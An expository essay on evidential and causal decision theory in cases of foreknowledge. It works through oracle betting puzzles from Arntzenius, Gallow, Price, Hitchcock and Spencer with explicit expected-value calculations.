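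Arntzenius uses Mary's case against the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing. People who follow EDT predictably end up richer in Newcomb's problem than people who follow CDT, and some defenders of EDT take this as evidence for their theory. If that argument works, Mary's predictable losses should count against EDT.

### Advice that depends on what you expect to do

This reply works only if CDT does better than EDT, and Arntzenius says it does. His causal decision theorist still thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning after she hears the announcement, so she backs them every time. But he assumes in a footnote that she has no credences about which bet she will make. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells works out what happens without this assumption.

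Let p be Mary's credence, after the announcement, that she will bet on the Yankees. If the oracle has said "you will win", she is certain that she will back the winning team, so her credence that the Yankees will win is also p. Her bet has no effect on the game, so CDT uses this same credence to score both bets:

U(Yankees) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

U(Red Sox) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

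CDT recommends the Yankees only if p is greater than 2/3. If the oracle has said "you will lose", Mary is certain that she will back the losing team. Her credence that the Yankees will win is then 1 − p, and the scores are

U(Yankees) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p

U(Red Sox) = (1 − p) × (−1) + p × 2 = 3p − 1

Now CDT recommends the Yankees only if p is less than 1/3.

Causal decision theory's advice to Mary is prediction-sensitive, meaning that it depends on her own prediction of what she will do. Her credence that she will take a particular bet can change which bet the theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the theory recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do.

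After "you will win", CDT recommends backing whichever team Mary already expects to back. After "you will lose", its advice undermines itself. If she expects to back the Yankees, CDT recommends the Red Sox, but once she expects to follow that advice, p falls below 1/3 and CDT recommends the Yankees. The bets tie only when p is exactly 1/3, where each has an expected value of zero. Wells compares this to Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, about a man who expects Death to be waiting in whichever city he chooses.

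Arntzenius's figures are still right for some agents. Suppose Mary initially thinks that she is equally likely to bet either way and that her bet is independent of the game. "You will win" then raises p to 0.9, and "you will lose" lowers it to 0.1. In both cases she still thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning, so CDT gives the Yankees bet an expected value of 0.7. CDT recommends the Yankees after either announcement if her initial credence that she will bet on them is between 2/11 and 9/11. But this recommendation doesn't last if she knows that she follows CDT, because she will then expect to bet on the Yankees. That pushes p towards 1, and after "you will lose" CDT recommends the Red Sox when p is high.

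Causal decision theorists also disagree with one another about cases like the one Mary faces after "you will win", where each bet is the better one if she is going to make it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sorts their theories into four groups, which give Mary different advice:

- Ralph Wedgwood, Gallow and others add up each option's payoffs across the two possible states. The Red Sox bet totals 2 − 1 = 1 and the Yankees bet totals 1 − 2 = −1, so she should back the Red Sox.
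- Jack Spencer and Fusco would permit either bet.
- James Joyce's answer depends on how likely she thought each bet was when she began deliberating.
- Johan Gustafsson and Arntzenius himself compare only the payoffs she gets if she does what she was expected to do. These are 2 for the Red Sox and 1 for the Yankees, so they agree with EDT.

Arntzenius criticises EDT for the bet it recommends. If Weatherson classifies the theories correctly, the theory Arntzenius goes on to defend recommends the same bet after the oracle says "you will win".

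### Whose winnings should we compare?

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong group of bets. Suppose people make 1,000 bets on each team and the Yankees win 90% of the time:

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | 900 bets at +1 | 100 bets at −2 | +0.70 |
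| Bets on the Red Sox | 100 bets at +2 | 900 bets at −1 | −0.70 |

People who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better than people who bet on the Yankees and heard the same announcement, but $1.40 worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. As Wells explains the objection, the overall average is the right guide before the oracle speaks, and EDT then recommends the Yankees. EDT recommends the Red Sox only after the announcement, when Mary can expect that bet to do better. Arntzenius's argument combines EDT's advice from after the announcement with the average from before it.

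Schwarz, in the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks that Ahmed's later version of this reply assumes EDT. Grouping the bets by what the bettor has heard means judging each bet by its average payoff given the bettor's evidence, as EDT does. Schwarz would instead compare bettors who face the same facts outside their control, such as which team will win. In games that the Yankees win, people who bet on them gain $1 and people who bet on the Red Sox lose $1. Schwarz admits to having no neutral argument for this grouping either, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

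Wells tries to repair Arntzenius's argument by letting the agent pay a small fee, before the series begins, to silence the oracle. A follower of EDT will pay, because she expects to gain 70 cents a game if the oracle is silent and lose 70 cents a game if it speaks. A follower of CDT would keep the fee and end up richer if she could count on backing the Yankees whatever she heard. She can't, because after "you will lose" CDT stops recommending the Yankees as soon as she expects to back them. So she pays too, and does no better than the follower of EDT. Wells concludes that the argument needs a different case, in which CDT's advice does not depend on what the agent expects to do.

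Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. A commenter on *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* argues more simply that if Mary can bet as she likes, the Yankees can't win 90% of the games while the oracle is always right. If she hears "you will win" and backs the Red Sox, the Red Sox must indeed win. But both conditions can hold if she always backs the same team. If she always backs the Red Sox, the oracle only has to say "you will lose" before the 90% of games that the Yankees win. With some other betting habits, there are games for which neither announcement would come true.

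### What changes if the bet changes?

Leong takes the case from an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that the oracle's announcement makes Mary's decision unstable. Suppose she hears "you will lose" and leans towards betting on the Red Sox, because she would lose less. If she is going to lose that bet, the Yankees will win, so she should bet on the Yankees instead. But then she would win, which contradicts the announcement.

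This is the same instability CDT has after "you will lose". The reasoning keeps the Yankees' victory fixed while changing the bet, and EDT doesn't do this. The loop doesn't arise after "you will win", because leaning towards the Red Sox gives Mary evidence that they will win. Leong agrees the instability is "fishy" but isn't sure it is a mistake, since the oracle might know how many times Mary will switch before she settles on a team.

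Leong instead relies on the principle that a prediction must hold only in the actual world. Suppose the Yankees will win, and Mary will back them if she hears "you will win". The oracle can then safely say "you will win" without knowing what would happen if she backed the Red Sox. Leong says the oracle would not have promised her a win if she were going to respond by backing the Red Sox.

Take this as the actual world: Mary hears "you will win", backs the Yankees, and they win. What would have happened if she had backed the Red Sox? We can't keep everything else the same, because she would then have lost a bet that the oracle truly said she would win. There are three ways to change just one other thing:

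| What changes | Announcement | Winner | Is the announcement true? | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game | "You will win" | Red Sox | yes | +2 |
| The announcement's truth | "You will win" | Yankees | no | −1 |
| The announcement | "You will lose" | Yankees | yes | −1 |

To see that these are the only three, let A be +1 if the oracle says "you will win" and −1 if it says "you will lose". Let B be +1 if Mary backs the Yankees and −1 if she backs the Red Sox, and let G be +1 if the Yankees win and −1 if the Red Sox do. The announcement is true when A × B × G = +1 and false when the product is −1. Switching the bet reverses the sign of B, so either A or G must also change or the announcement's truth must change. (All three could change together, but nobody in this debate proposes that.)

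Under EDT, the result of the game can vary with the bet Mary supposes she makes. She holds fixed the announcement that she will win and her certainty that it is true, so when she supposes that she backs the Red Sox, she has to suppose that they win. Under CDT, the truth of the announcement can vary with her bet, because she bets too late to affect what the oracle has said and has no influence on the players. On Leong's view, what the oracle announces can vary with her bet.

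Mary's payoff depends only on her bet and the game, so she gets the same amount whether the announcement changes or becomes false. Leong's diagnosis therefore does not by itself tell her to back the Yankees. If she keeps her credence p and lets the announcement vary with her bet, the two bets get the same scores as under CDT, and the advice is still prediction-sensitive. To get steady advice to back the Yankees, she would have to set aside what she has heard and ask which betting habit does best over the whole series. Leong doesn't give a rule for doing this.

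### Does this undermine two-boxing?

Leong claims that both EDT and CDT take the oracle's prediction to apply in every counterfactual. This is right about EDT if "counterfactual" is used loosely, as it is on the forum. Once Mary hears "you will win", EDT considers only worlds in which she hears those words and they are true. But the claim is wrong about CDT, because CDT's value of 2 − 3p for the Red Sox bet includes cases in which Mary hears "you will win" and then loses.

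Leong then argues that if Mary would have heard something different, the past is not fixed across counterfactuals, and the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on a fixed past. Leong acknowledges that Newcomb's predictor doesn't announce its forecast, but thinks the betting case still refutes the general assumption of a fixed past.

However, the oracle's being right in the actual world doesn't imply that it would have said something different if Mary had bet differently. An inerrant oracle might still have said "you will win" and been wrong. To rule this out, we have to assume that the oracle is counterfactually correct and that the counterfactual backtracks from Mary's bet to the earlier announcement. Two-boxers reject that kind of backtracking in Newcomb's problem, and the betting case gives them no new reason to accept it. Restricting correctness to the actual world helps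 them, because the argument for taking both boxes depends on there being possible worlds in which the predictor is wrong.

Leong's claim is more plausible if it is about Mary's dispositions. The oracle relies on her disposition to back the Yankees if she hears "you will win". She had it before the oracle spoke, so a different disposition could have caused a different announcement without backtracking. This is consistent with CDT, which also recommends writing a one-boxing program if the predictor hasn't read it yet. But once Mary has heard the announcement, it is too late for her to change the disposition that led to it.

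Another commenter on Leong's post objects that if Mary hears "you will win", backs the Red Sox because of it and loses, then whatever spoke to her was not an oracle. She lost in the actual world, so restricting the prediction to the actual world does not excuse the error. That is correct, but it doesn't contradict Leong, who says only that an oracle will take Mary's response into account before it speaks.

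Nesov defends stipulating that the prediction is correct in every world the agent considers. The agent doesn't yet know which choice she will make, so when she supposes that she makes a particular choice, she can also suppose that it fulfils the prediction. Leong replies that this may be a reasonable way to construct counterfactuals, even though the problem as stated does not require it.

### Someone who fixes the game

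One commenter on Leong's post replaces the oracle with someone who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins or loses her bet. The commenter says that EDT's strategy is then correct, and CDT recommends it too. After a promise that she will win, whichever team she backs will win because she backed it, so she should choose the bet that pays $2. After a promise that she will lose, she should choose the bet that costs only $1.

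EDT gives the same advice in both stories because, once Mary has heard the announcement, each bet leads to the same payoff in both. To see why the advice makes money only in the story with the fixer, let w be the share of games before which she hears that she will win. Her average return per game is

always back the Yankees: w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−2) = 3w − 2

always back the Red Sox: w × 2 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 3w − 1

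For any given w, the share of her bets that Mary wins, backing the Red Sox is worth $1 more per bet than backing the Yankees. If a fixer can set w as he likes, whichever team she backs, she should back the Red Sox. But an oracle's announcements have to match games that the Yankees win 90% of the time, so w depends on her choice. If she always backs the Yankees, w is 0.9 and she gains an average of $0.70 per bet. If she always backs the Red Sox, w is 0.1 and she loses an average of $0.70.

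So Mary's betting habit affects how often she hears good news from the oracle, as Leong's diagnosis suggests. But each time she bets, she has already heard the announcement, and changing her bet then would not improve the earlier announcements.

The difficulty arises because the oracle forecasts Mary's bet and the game together. One of Leong's commenters asks why it doesn't just say who will win the game, and Leong replies that the combined forecast makes the thought experiment interesting. Other commenters compare two announcements about a taxi. If an oracle says that the taxi will arrive in one minute, you may as well get your coat, because the taxi is coming whether you do or not. If it says "You will grab your coat in time for the taxi", it is also forecasting your own choice, and it is much less clear how to respond. If the oracle had told Mary that the Yankees would win, backing them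 would have been the right choice under both EDT and CDT.

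## Does a foretold outcome stay fixed when your choice cannot affect it?

Some versions of CDT deal badly with announcements like the one that a taxi is coming, even though these seem easy to act on because you can't influence what the oracle foretells. Philosophers also disagree about what to do when the oracle describes something you can't control in terms of something you can.

Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events it is about. You may know that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but you know this from past winters, so it isn't foreknowledge. A time traveller who remembers next winter's snow has foreknowledge. Gallow calls any source of foreknowledge "the oracle", whether a time traveller, a prophetic dream or a crystal ball.

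Earlier facts usually lead to both the forecast and the choice in Newcomb's problem, whereas with Gallow's oracle the later event causes the earlier announcement. Foreknowledge may well be impossible, but Gallow needs to assume only that you could reasonably take seriously the possibility that you have it.

### A bet you know you will lose

In Gallow's case Foreknown Loss, someone is about to flip a fair coin and offers you a bet. It costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so you would either gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, the oracle tells you the coin will land tails.

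You should obviously decline. To get this answer, however, CDT needs a view about what would happen if you bet. One natural view is that the probability of each result is simply its chance, which is 50% for a fair coin. The expected value of betting is then

U(bet) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25

According to CDT, the bet is worth $25 at every world, including the worlds where the coin lands tails, and declining is worth nothing. CDT therefore recommends the bet whatever the oracle announces. Gallow calls this "terrible advice".

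The calculation also breaks a plausible rule called Strong Centering: if you do in fact perform an act, then the world that would result from performing it is the actual world. At a world where you bet and the coin lands tails, betting would therefore certainly lose you $50. But if we add this rule and change nothing else, betting is still worth $25 at the worlds where you decline. Let c be your credence that you will bet. Then

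U(bet) = c × (−50) + (1 − c) × 25 = 25 − 75c

CDT now recommends betting if c is below 1/3 and declining if it is above 1/3. As with Mary after she hears "you will lose", CDT recommends against whichever option you settle on. Gallow thinks the advice is even harder to defend here, because if you decline, you still know that the coin will land tails and that betting would have lost you money.

Gallow's solution starts from an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on heads, someone flips the coin, and it lands heads. It now seems certain that you would have won if you had taken the bet, although the chance of winning was 50% when you declined. When we imagine you taking the bet, we keep both the coin's chances and its result the same, because your decision affected neither.

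Gallow turns this into a principle called Causal Independence. If your choice has no causal influence on whether something is the case, then it would still have been the case, or still not have been, whatever you had chosen. The bet doesn't influence the coin, so at every world where the coin lands tails, it would also have landed tails if you had made the other choice. You are certain that you are in one of those worlds, so

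U(bet) = 1 × (−50) = −50

EDT gives the same answer. The announcement also stays true across the choice:

| | Oracle's announcement | Coin | True? | You get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You bet | "Tails" | tails | yes | −$50 |
| You decline | "Tails" | tails | yes | $0 |

The oracle is counterfactually correct about the coin, but this takes no special power. The coin lands the same way in both worlds, so an oracle that is right in the actual world will also be right in the counterfactual one if it makes the same announcement there.

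Causal Independence is hard to satisfy if the laws of nature are deterministic. Your choice has no influence on the laws or on how the universe began, so the principle implies that both would have been the same if you had chosen differently. But the same laws and the same beginning would lead to the same choice. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that standard theories of counterfactuals must therefore let either the laws or the beginning differ. Lewis's theory allows a small violation of the laws. This is a problem for the general theory of counterfactuals, and it doesn't make the foreknown bet any more attractive.

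### Marking the gift with the toy

In Sticker, one gift holds a toy from Santa and the other holds coal, and you put a sticker on either your own gift or your sister's. The oracle announces that the gift you mark holds the toy. As with the coin, you have no influence over who gets the toy. But whether the announcement is true also depends on where you put the sticker, which you control.

Say that getting the toy is worth 1 to you and getting the coal is worth 0. Before the oracle speaks, you give each of these worlds a credence of 1/4:

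| World | Santa gave you | You mark | The marked gift holds | Value to you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy/Yours | the toy | your gift | the toy | 1 |
| Toy/Hers | the toy | her gift | the coal | 1 |
| Coal/Yours | the coal | your gift | the coal | 0 |
| Coal/Hers | the coal | her gift | the toy | 0 |

The announcement rules out Toy/Hers and Coal/Yours, and your credence in each of the other two rises to 1/2. EDT then recommends marking your own gift, because you must be in Toy/Yours (worth 1) if you mark yours and in Coal/Hers (worth 0) if you mark hers.

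CDT holds the toy's location fixed. If you are in Toy/Yours, you would have the toy whichever gift you marked, and if you are in Coal/Hers, you would have the coal. Both acts have an expected value of 1/2, so CDT is indifferent between them.

CDT can be indifferent only because it gives weight to worlds where the marked gift holds coal. The oracle's actual announcement is false in those worlds, though the oracle might have announced something else there. Whether it would have doesn't affect CDT's evaluation, since your payoff depends only on where the toy is.

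Gallow argues that we can't hold all of the past fixed when we imagine you choosing differently, even though the oracle spoke before you chose and we usually do hold the past fixed. Your choice helps to determine what the marked gift holds, which causes the announcement, which may in turn influence your choice. The choice is then part of its own causal past, so holding all of that past fixed would mean holding the choice fixed while also imagining it to be different. Gallow instead imagines that you choose independently of anything that would normally influence you, and then works out what else would change, which does not include the toy's location.

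### Hitchcock's rule

Christopher Hitchcock works within the causal tradition, but he agrees with EDT that you should mark your own gift. His *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* builds on a paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who thought that causal decision theorists should treat choices as interventions. An intervention is an act that comes from outside the usual network of causes, so performing it is not evidence about whatever normally causes acts of that kind.

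Gallow shows that the resulting rule differs from orthodox CDT only in the order of two steps. Both start with the credences you would have without any evidence. The orthodox theory conditions on your evidence and then supposes the act. Hitchcock supposes the act and then conditions on the evidence. In Sticker, the steps are:

| Rule | Act | After the first step | After the second step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
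| Orthodox CDT | mark yours | ½ Toy/Yours, ½ Coal/Hers | ½ Toy/Yours, ½ Coal/Yours | ½ |
| Orthodox CDT | mark hers | ½ Toy/Yours, ½ Coal/Hers | ½ Toy/Hers, ½ Coal/Hers | ½ |
| Hitchcock | mark yours | ½ Toy/Yours, ½ Coal/Yours | Toy/Yours | 1 |
| Hitchcock | mark hers | ½ Toy/Hers, ½ Coal/Hers | Coal/Hers | 0 |

Under the orthodox order, you start out certain that the oracle is right, but supposing an act can then take you to worlds where its announcement is false. Under Hitchcock's order, you remove those worlds at the end.

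If your evidence is about things your act can't affect, the order of supposing and conditioning usually makes no difference. In Foreknown Loss, both rules value the bet at −$50 if we hold the coin fixed. Hitchcock's order gives that result even if we use only the coin's chances, because supposing that you bet splits your credence evenly between heads and tails, and conditioning on the announcement then rules out heads. So Hitchcock can avoid the bad bet without Causal Independence. But his method also makes the oracle's prediction decisive in Sticker, where your choice affects whether the prediction is true.

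Gallow thinks this is a mistake, and compares Sticker to the choice between Lefty and Righty, where taking Lefty is evidence of more money but doesn't get you more money. Similarly, marking your own gift with the sticker gives you good evidence that you have the toy, but doesn't get you the toy. Gallow thinks people confuse control over what they should believe with control over what is true.

To test this, Gallow imagines that your sister is choosing where to put the sticker while you look inside the gifts. She values the toy at $100 and has to pay $90 to mark her own gift. Both EDT and Hitchcock's rule recommend paying, since marking her own gift scores 100 − 90 = 10 and marking yours scores 0. But if you see the toy in her gift, you know she would have it without paying, and if you see coal, you know the sticker won't turn it into a toy. Either way, she seems to be wasting $90.

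An evidential decision theorist can object that your sister hasn't looked inside the gifts, and that she should act on her own evidence. Gallow's test is persuasive if you already think an act is worth choosing only for what it would bring about, but less so if you think it can also be worth choosing for what it indicates.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern raises a similar objection to Hitchcock, using an example from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the thousand houses in your neighbourhood at random and break into it tonight. A crystal ball that is never wrong shows you that your front door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick the door down yourself, but that would hurt your foot and not deter the burglar.

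Suppose that only you or the burglar might break the door. On Hitchcock's rule, if you kick it down, the crystal ball's picture of the broken door is no evidence about the burglar, and the probability of a burglary is 1/1000. If you don't kick it, the burglar must have broken it, so a burglary is certain. Under this rule, you should therefore kick down your own door if you care enough about your possessions. But the kick has no influence on which house the burglar picks, so Stern argues that a causal decision theorist should leave the door alone. Stern claims only that Hitchcock's rule fails to capture causal reasoning, not that leaving the door alone is the rational choice, and proposes a rule that holds the foretold event itself fixed.

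Sticker also counts against Meek and Glymour's view of the debate. They thought that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what kind of thing a choice is, not about what makes a choice rational. If you treat marking your gift as an intervention, it is no longer evidence about its usual causes. After the oracle's announcement, however, it is still evidence that you have the toy. EDT and CDT therefore still recommend different choices, so their proponents must disagree about what makes a choice rational, as Gallow argues.

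### Price's coins

In his 1981 paper on causal decision theory, Lewis set aside cases where agents think they may have foreknowledge of chance events, calling them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". The following year he wrote to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz about a soldier who learns that he will survive a battle and must decide whether to buy armour. Lewis found it "completely unclear" what the soldier should do.

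Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Lewis could not set these cases aside, because his views about chance commit him to an answer. Lewis held that your credence in an event should normally equal what you take its chance to be, a rule he called the Principal Principle. He made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as direct news about how a chance process will turn out. Lewis thought that if you know a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses, it would be a blunder to give heads on one of those tosses a credence of only 1/2.

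In Price's main example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Based on the chances alone, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. But Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet on the toss. If you use this information, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50. Lewis's exception seems to require you to use it and bet on tails.

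Price then adds the option of not betting. This should make no difference, since nobody has a reason to refuse a free bet. But Satan has told you only how likely heads is if you bet. CDT uses your unconditional credence in heads, and Price argues that the only figure available is the coin's 50% chance. CDT would then recommend heads. Lewis therefore has three options, and Price thinks each is bad. If he recommends heads in both versions, he ignores inadmissible evidence. If he recommends tails in both, he departs from CDT. If he recommends tails in the original version and heads in the new one, then merely being allowed to refuse the bet changes which bet is best.

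A causal decision theorist can reply that your unconditional credence in heads also depends on how likely you think you are to bet. Suppose your credence that you will bet is b, and that you think heads is 50% likely if you don't. Your credence in heads is then

0.01b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.49b

With these payoffs, CDT recommends tails whenever your credence in heads is below 1/3, which happens when b is above about 0.34. Either bet is better than no bet, so if you know you follow CDT, you can be certain you will bet. Your credence in heads is then 0.01, and CDT recommends tails in both versions. This reply assumes that you can have credences about your own choices while deliberating. Price would probably resist that assumption, since he accepts the slogan that "deliberation crowds out prediction".

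Price's third case looks more like Newcomb's problem. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails in 99% of the cases where people take only the opaque box and heads in 99% of the cases where they take both. EDT gives the options the same scores as in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Price thinks that someone willing to follow Satan's evidence about the coin bet should follow it here too and take only the opaque box.

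But Lewis can let Satan's evidence guide his credences and still take both boxes. Whatever credence in tails the evidence gives him, under CDT taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more than taking one, as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's exception to the Principal Principle concerns what to believe about the coin, and doesn't imply that the coin would have landed differently if he had taken only one box.

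### Does your choice cause the coin to land tails?

Price expects this reply and questions the view of causation behind it. He models his challenge on a proposal about chance by the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on how much confidence a given body of evidence supports. On this view, once you have taken all your evidence into account, your reasonable credences must match the chances. If Satan's crystal ball justifies 99% confidence in tails, then the chance of tails given that evidence is 99%.

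Price suggests treating causation in the same way. On his proposal, EviCausalism, B causally depends on A if an expert agent deciding whether to bring about A would take A to change the probability of B. Taking one box then causes the coin to land tails, and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, so CDT and EDT both recommend one box. According to Gallow, Price would also accept that putting the sticker on your own gift causes Santa to have given you the toy.

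Price accepts that a person may keep the ordinary notion of "cause" instead of this one, but says they should then admit that in these strange cases the rational choice follows the evidence and not the causes. Price compares two-boxers to an imaginary philosopher who insists on betting on heads despite Satan's warning, because the coin is fair and heads pays more.

The comparison is unfair to two-boxers. The table-thumper ignores evidence about how the coin will land, while a two-boxer can accept all of it. She can be 99% confident, given that she is taking both boxes, that the coin will land heads, and still think that taking only one box would have got her nothing.

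Gallow doesn't argue separately against Price's account of causation. He assumes that the sticker doesn't affect what Santa did, and explains the opposite intuition as an illusion of control. That is a reasonable starting point for a causal decision theorist, but it won't persuade anyone who, like Price, wants to know why causation in this sense should guide our choices.

Price and Liu (2018) explore that question in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* with an example from Michael Dummett. Suppose you discover that an envelope never contains a bill if you say "Click!" before opening it, and nobody can find an ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!" Price and Liu add a charge of twopence each time. A causal decision theorist should then stay silent, because the envelope's contents are already settled and staying silent saves the money.

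They then ask how the causal decision theorist knows that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of a bill. If she answers that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why rational choice should always respect that restriction. She could instead define causes as whatever it is rational to use as a means, but then she can't appeal to causation to decide whether saying "Click!" is rational. She could also borrow Gallow's test and point out that someone who had seen inside the envelope would tell you to save your twopence. Evidential decision theorists will reply, as they do in Sticker, that you haven't seen inside.

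Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, defend the causal side more stubbornly. They think a causal decision theorist can accept Price's comparison and still bet on heads against Satan's advice. She will probably lose, but two-boxers also expect to end up poorer than one-boxers and don't regard that as proof of irrationality. On their view, each side can make the other's choice look absurd without showing that it is irrational. They are right that Price hasn't refuted someone who insists on betting on heads, but a causal decision theorist doesn't have to make that bet. If she holds the coin's outcome fixed, she can bet on tails in Price's first case and still take both boxes in his third.

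### Could there be such an oracle?

Spencer (2020), in *No Crystal Balls*, defends CDT differently. Following Hall, he says that the world contains crystal balls if the present carries news of parts of the future that are still undetermined. The news might come from tea leaves or a time traveller's brain. Spencer argues that crystal balls are impossible, so they can't provide counterexamples to CDT, and that Lewis didn't need to restrict his defence of it.

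Spencer also wants to defend the view that your credences should always match what you expect the present chances to be, which is a simpler rule about chance than Lewis's. Foreknown Loss would be a counterexample if the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails while you were rightly certain that it would land tails. According to Gallow, Spencer thinks that if you have foreknowledge of tails, the chance of heads is zero. The original calculation then becomes 0 × 100 + 1 × (−50) = −50, and CDT recommends declining even without Causal Independence.

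Spencer and Gallow therefore agree about the bet but disagree about why the $25 calculation is wrong. Spencer rejects the assumption that the coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads. Gallow accepts it but denies that this chance is the probability that you would win if you bet. Morgenbesser's example supports Gallow, because it involves no oracle and the two probabilities still differ. But for someone without foreknowledge, both methods value the bet at $25, since her credence in heads is 50%. If Spencer is right that foreknowledge of undetermined events is impossible, the simpler method may never mislead a well-informed agent.

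However, a decision theory also has to work for people who are mistaken about what is possible. Hall notes that a person need only reasonably believe there is a crystal ball. Someone might have good evidence both that the coin is fair and that the oracle can be trusted. Spencer would tell her to revise her view of the chances. Until she does, the simpler method recommends a bet she is sure she will lose, while Gallow's method gives the right recommendation whether or not her beliefs are consistent.

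Spencer's argument also doesn't settle what to do in Sticker. If the world is deterministic, it is already determined where you will put the sticker, so an oracle that reports this is not a crystal ball in Hall's sense. After the oracle tells you that the gift you mark holds the toy, EDT still recommends marking your own gift, and CDT is still indifferent.

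## What if your choice does affect the foretold outcome?

In Foreknown Loss, you know that the coin will land tails, and you also know that it would land tails whether or not you bet. These are separate pieces of knowledge, though they are easy to confuse. When your choice influences the outcome, you can know that something will happen without knowing that it will happen whatever you do.

In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, you have to go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will choose and is waiting for you there. You are certain that he predicted correctly, so you are certain that you will meet him. But you are also certain that you would escape if you went to the other city, because he wouldn't follow you. If escaping is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, CDT values each city at your credence that you will go to the other one, so it recommends whichever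 city you think you are less likely to visit.

To be certain that something will happen whatever you do, you must think that in every epistemically possible world it happens and would still have happened had you chosen differently. Gallow thinks people who overlook this fall for a "fatalistic illusion". It is the reverse of the illusion of control in Sticker, where your choice affects what you should believe about whether you have the toy, but not whether you have it. In *Death in Damascus*, you will be certain of dying whichever city you pick, yet your choice affects whether you die.

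### The pauper's armour

Lewis's letter about the soldier and the armour raises the same issue with an oracle. The philosopher Adam Bales discusses the case as the Pauper's Problem, and Gallow puts numbers on it. You are a pauper whom the prince will send into battle tomorrow. You could spend your life's savings on armour, which would raise your chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. Before you decide, the oracle tells you that you will survive. You care ten times as much about your life as about your savings:

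| | You survive | You die |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the armour | 10 | 0 |
| Keep your savings | 11 | 1 |

Without the oracle, buying the armour is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and keeping your savings is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so both EDT and CDT recommend buying. After the announcement, you are certain that you will survive whether or not you buy the armour. Under EDT, buying is now worth 10 and keeping your savings is worth 11, so EDT recommends going into battle without armour.

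For CDT, we need to know what each act would lead to in each world that is still possible. Gallow assumes Strong Centering, so the act you in fact perform would lead to what in fact happens, which is that you survive. The other act would lead to survival or death according to its chances. (Causal Independence doesn't apply, since the armour does influence whether you survive.)

| | If you in fact buy | If you in fact keep your savings |
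|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 10 | 9 |
| Value of keeping your savings | 2 | 11 |

Let c be your credence that you will buy. Then

U(buy) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

U(keep) = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

The two are equal when c is 1/5. CDT recommends buying if c is higher and keeping your savings if c is lower, so its advice is again prediction-sensitive. As with Mary after she hears "you will win", following the advice makes you more confident that it was right.

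The announcement also affects c, because people who survive battles have usually bought armour. Suppose you initially thought you were equally likely to buy it or not, and the oracle was going to report the outcome either way. Hearing that you will survive then raises c from 0.5 to 0.9. In general, an initial credence of b becomes 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)), which is below 1/5 only if b was below 1/37. So under CDT, most paupers should buy the armour even after hearing that they will survive.

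Gallow tests these values by imagining a friend making the decision. If she keeps her savings, she survives, whereas buying the armour would have cost her everything and left her with a 10% risk of dying. If she buys the armour, it very probably saves her life. Either way, she has chosen the better option. Gallow doesn't think rational advice should depend on what you expect to do, but he thinks CDT is right about how much each option would achieve.

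EDT and CDT also differ about which worlds the prophecy has to be true in. Under EDT, you consider only worlds in which you survive. Under CDT, you start from those same worlds, but if you are a buyer and suppose that you keep your savings, you give 90% of the weight to a world in which you die and what the oracle actually said is false.

Even if the oracle is counterfactually correct, you may still need the armour. Suppose you buy it and survive, but would have died without it. If you hadn't bought it, the oracle would have correctly predicted your death. To conclude that you don't need armour, you have to know that the prediction you actually heard would still have been true if you hadn't bought any, which means already knowing that you would have survived.

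Over many battles, a pauper who follows EDT also does worse than one who ignores the oracle and always buys armour. If the oracle says that you will die, EDT values buying at 0 and keeping your savings at 1, so a pauper who follows EDT never buys. She survives only 10% of the time and averages 2, while one who always buys averages 9. A defender of EDT can reply, as Ahmed and Price did about Mary, that among paupers who have heard the same announcement, those without armour are better off. CDT can't guarantee an average of 9 either. After "you will die", it values buying at 9 − 9c and keeping your savings at 1 + c, where c is your confidence that you will buy, so it recommends against buying once c is above 80%.

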